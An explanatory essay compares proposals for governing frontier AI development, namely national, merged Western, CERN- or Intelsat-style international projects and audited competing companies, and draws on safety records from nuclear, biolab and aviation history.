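A national or international project to build frontier AI could end up paying the same companies that build it now, so the proposals differ less in who would write the code than their names suggest. Contractor-run government laboratories such as Los Alamos may therefore be a closer precedent for such a project than an army or a university.

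### A new Manhattan Project

The best-known plan for a national project is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of ordinary ones.

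The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on contractors too. The Army was in charge, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, attribute such plans to the fear that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They oppose a race because the United States might lose it, because it could start a war, and because hurried developers could lose control of the AI. They see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash program might provoke it to do so.

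The commission did not mention safety in its recommendation. Anyone arguing for a national project on safety grounds has to rely on other advantages of states, mainly that they can vet staff, classify research and ignore quarterly profits.

State ownership doesn't guarantee that dangerous technology stays secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, documents how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would stay close behind and leave the leader little time for safety research. The NSA and the CIA have since lost hacking tools, which resemble model weights more closely than bomb designs do. These cases can't show how often states fail to keep secrets, because successful secrets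 attract no attention.

A project without investors can still be rushed. The Air Force skipped safety checks on its first Minuteman missile during the Cuban missile crisis, and the stated purpose of the commission's program would be to race. The US Navy's reactor program stayed safe through decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union, but it had a technical office that could refuse an unsafe ship. The commission proposed no such office, so outside regulators would have to restrain the project, and they have often struggled to enforce rules against other parts of government.

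Some supporters of public control care more about power than about accidents. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. That argument could hold even if governments had more accidents than firms. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control in the name of safety and security. This pattern is a reason to examine such calls skeptically, but some may still be right. Governments took control of nuclear weapons, for example, and few people would want a market in them.

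The United States has no program like the one the commission proposed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have committed over $5 billion to 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each. These projects use AI to speed up scientific research, so their safety record will be weak evidence of how the government would manage a frontier training run. The government's language is closer to the commission's. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race and intends to win it.

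### One merged Western project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a broader merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which one project would replace all the competing Western ones. The strongest reason for merging is that a project with no Western rivals would have less reason to neglect safety for speed. It would also have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them.

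A calculation supports the security argument for a merged project. If five companies each have a 5 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 percent. A merged project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed below that. The same reasoning applies to accidents, since each additional developer could make a serious mistake. But a merged project would attract more determined spies, and Forethought considers the net effect on theft unclear.

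It is also unclear how pooling all Western computing power would affect the race with China. Pooling might lengthen the West's lead and so allow more time for safety, since a country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to fix a fault and still be ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had justified pooling by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

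Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging frontier AI projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. Part of its argument is that without competing projects, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Older cases support that concern. Outsiders were the first to notice the failures at Dugway, Fort Detrick, Lanzhou and Pirbright, and an inspector from another company exposed TEPCO's falsified records. A merged AI project might leave no outsiders who understood its work well enough to notice or expose such failures.

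Evidence that developers take more care without rivals is mixed. American mines became more dangerous when metal prices rose, but Soviet plutonium plants took risks to raise output even though they had no commercial competitors. Merging AI developers would remove the pressure of competition, but a government deadline could easily replace it.

Forethought also argues that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. This agrees with evidence from older technologies, such as the very different results the US Army and Navy had in running reactors. Forethought suggests two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

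### A CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution for trustworthy AI similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The institution would do some of its work in open programs with universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle research that needs more security. Its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. Two expert boards would check whether the work served the institution's mission and how it scaled up and released its systems, but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

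The safety premise is that gifted scientists with good resources and freedom to choose their research will build AI people can trust, provided the public can see and question their work. Scientists have been much better at correcting one another's findings than one another's laboratory habits. Meselson abandoned the Soviet explanation for the Sverdlovsk outbreak after his own team's fieldwork. But at Texas Tech and UCLA, professors had plenty of freedom, and safety staff who saw problems couldn't make the professors change. The proposed boards might have the same weakness if they can only advise.

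The new laboratory would also face commercial pressure. The Centre for Future Generations wants it to strengthen Europe's economy from the first day, work closely with industry and operate as efficiently as a technology startup. These are reasonable aims for public money, but they would make the laboratory less like CERN, which does no military work and publishes its results. CERN's success is good evidence that countries can share an expensive machine, but weak evidence that they could jointly guard something that every member, and many outsiders, would like to copy.

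*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a more practical argument for an international institution. It suggests that concentrating AI development could be an efficient way to make it safe and secure if each additional developer brings large risks at the start. A new company has to build its security and train its staff before it can work safely, but it may start work before then.

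In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the preferred model is Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six of the nine founding countries listed in the proposal. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down its data centers.

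Those switches are the proposal's most promising safety feature, because a country could use one without persuading the people running the project. They are intended mainly to stop the United States from seizing control, but they could also stop a dangerous training run. Their usefulness for that would depend on whether the other countries had experts who could recognize a dangerous run. Shared control could also cause the kind of confusion over responsibility seen at Pirbright. According to the proposal itself, bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, and having more participants could make secrets harder to protect.

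Nuclear history gives another reason for doubt. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One work in Hatz's review attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. China could object for the same reason to an AI project with a built-in American majority. If China stayed out, the project's members would still be in a race with it.

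### Competing companies under outside checks

The last arrangement leaves development with the current companies but tries to make unsafe behavior more expensive. It assumes that companies fear losses, which the evidence supports when harm is frequent and visible, and for reactors whose owners lose money whenever a regulator closes them. The assumption is weakest for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

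*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that outsiders know too little about AI companies' safety measures to establish who is liable when something goes wrong. It proposes detailed safety documentation, drawing on the law and practice of nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. Such records would help a court decide whether a company had ignored a warning, but they could also tempt managers to avoid writing warnings down.

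Nuclear power offers one model of liability for disasters that no single company could pay for. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident, and under later amendments all reactor owners contribute if the damage exceeds one owner's insurance. The limit weakens the incentive to be careful, but sharing the cost gives owners a reason to watch each other. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, so they have less reason to inspect their rivals.

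Companies could still cooperate on safety voluntarily. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from trying. Felstead surveys legal changes that would protect such work without letting companies divide up the market. Such changes would remove one obstacle, though a company might still prefer to keep an embarrassing accident from its competitors.

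There are few precedents for industries restraining themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six efforts that were relevant to AI and reasonably well documented. One reason is that governments developed many of the most powerful dual-use technologies themselves. Simpson and colleagues are more hopeful and draw four lessons from voluntary measures in aviation and four from nuclear power. But they chose two industries in which safety is paramount and consortia helped improve it. Studying successes can identify useful practices but reveals little about how often they work, a problem that also affects the research on high-reliability organizations.

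### Does the older evidence transfer?

All of these tests are based on the assumption that some lessons from reactors, viruses and chemical plants apply to AI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz lists the usual objections to such analogies. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one main purpose. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Private companies play a much larger part in developing it, and experts disagree about its dangers.

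Hatz still finds it useful to compare AI with nuclear weapons, even if the two are not closely alike, partly because the differences can be instructive. If inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a model, an AI treaty needs another method of verification. Nuclear history also provides concepts such as deterrence, and it shows that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology.

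Four differences between AI and older technologies most limit comparisons of safety culture. The first is that AI developers understand their hazard less well than naval engineers understand a reactor, so detailed procedures for AI could be wrong. Habits such as reporting odd results and listening to junior staff should matter more when nobody knows what the next fault will look like, so the older evidence on those habits probably transfers better to AI than the evidence on particular rules.

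Models can also be copied, so a single theft of model weights might be irreversible. By contrast, a criticality accident affects one building and most laboratory infections stop with one person, so an organization could have a small accident every year and still have a tolerable record. Accident rates in chemistry are therefore a poor guide to how well an institution would protect AI. The losses at the NSA, the CIA and Microsoft are more relevant, although there are too few to rank militaries, firms and universities.

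AI also lacks an agreed measure of safe operation, whereas nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and the Navy can count aircraft landings. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong, and Kroll and colleagues argue that good benchmark scores don't establish that a whole system is safe. An AI company could therefore copy the Navy's practices for years without learning whether they worked. A developer who trains a model badly may not find out until long after its release, rather than within seconds, as a sailor may after setting the landing gear wrongly.

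Finally, AI companies are racing each other at the same time as countries are. The power companies that founded INPO mostly faced neither kind of race, and the nuclear weapons plants faced only the one between states. Racing can also undermine safety improvements. In one model in Hatz's review, investment in safety may increase the total risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

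These differences weaken any forecast that a military, firm or university would run frontier AI as safely as it ran another technology. They matter less for findings that recur across very different technologies, such as the value of giving someone outside the chain of production the power to stop the work.

### When good practices become rituals

Some AI safety researchers want AI companies to learn from high-reliability organizations such as airlines. Airlines train crews to challenge a captain who is making a mistake, because colleagues too timid to speak up have contributed to crashes. They also put more people in the cockpit than an ordinary flight needs, so that someone can help when the workload suddenly rises. An AI company could easily copy these habits by training junior engineers to question senior researchers and keeping enough staff on duty to handle two alarms at once.

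Skeptics reply that many practices won't suit AI development. A checklist works in aviation because experts already know most of what can go wrong and can rehearse it in a simulator. AI researchers often don't know what to put on the list. If a company adopts a burdensome procedure that rarely seems to help, its staff will be tempted to skip steps, which could start the normalization of deviance that the procedure was meant to prevent.

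Time is another obstacle. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported that a high-reliability program reduced its serious safety events to zero, but this took eight or nine years. The group counted only harm that followed a departure from the accepted standard of care, so the total depended partly on its own judgment. Even if the improvement was real, frontier AI companies may replace their main models many times in that time.

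Although Kroll and colleagues think older lessons apply to AI, they warn against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documents that cover the model but leave out the organization around it. They cite Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because a similar one had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A regulator who accepted an AI company's procedures because they had worked on submarines would make much the same mistake.

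Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who look for faults in everything. These measures could become rituals too, and a useful test is whether they ever change a decision. If a company's chief internal critic has never delayed anything, either the company is exceptionally safe or its decision-makers ignore the critic's objections.

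### Auditing companies without changing their owners

Audits might change how companies behave without a merger or nationalization. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify what developers claim about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including training details, decisions about computing power and records of how managers handled risks. The audits would cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

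The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and a minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
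| 3 | A fuller picture, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, which could happen within days of an update. Automated checks would track the fastest changes, while auditors would periodically examine slower ones, such as changes in safety culture. The company's board would get the full findings, and the public would get a summary. This is more ambitious than the annual review of procedures that Anthropic promised, and probably than what companies have accepted under the White House Accord.

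The most obvious objection is that a company could choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also urge research into other ways of paying auditors. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American oversight board supervises the accountants of listed companies. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that test AI models or certify products, so they could benefit from the demand it would create. This is a reason to have someone else supervise the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

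Until level 4 is feasible, auditors also can't rule out serious deception by a company, like TEPCO's. Staff interviews help if employees trust the auditor to protect them, but employees would probably say little to an auditor who had exposed an informant, as TEPCO's regulator did.

An auditor may also find a danger but lack the power to make the company fix it, as happened to INPO at Peach Bottom. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will require audits, so that a bad result would cost the company money. This might persuade a company to fix a known fault between projects, but is less likely to stop a promising training run, because the company could decide the model would be worth more than a lost contract.

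Qualified auditors are also scarce. Many people with the right expertise already work for the companies, and expanding auditing quickly could fill audit teams with people who can check documents but not training methods. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Their focus on the whole organization answers part of Kroll and colleagues' criticism, but nobody has yet tested whether AI audits reduce accidents.

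Such a test would be difficult because good auditing, like honest reporting, can raise the number of recorded incidents. Researchers would learn more if some companies began audits several months before others, because researchers could then compare how the two groups respond to the same surprise drill. But the accord gives its six companies the same deadline, so the main comparison group is companies outside it, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, whose published safety practices already differed from those of most of the six.
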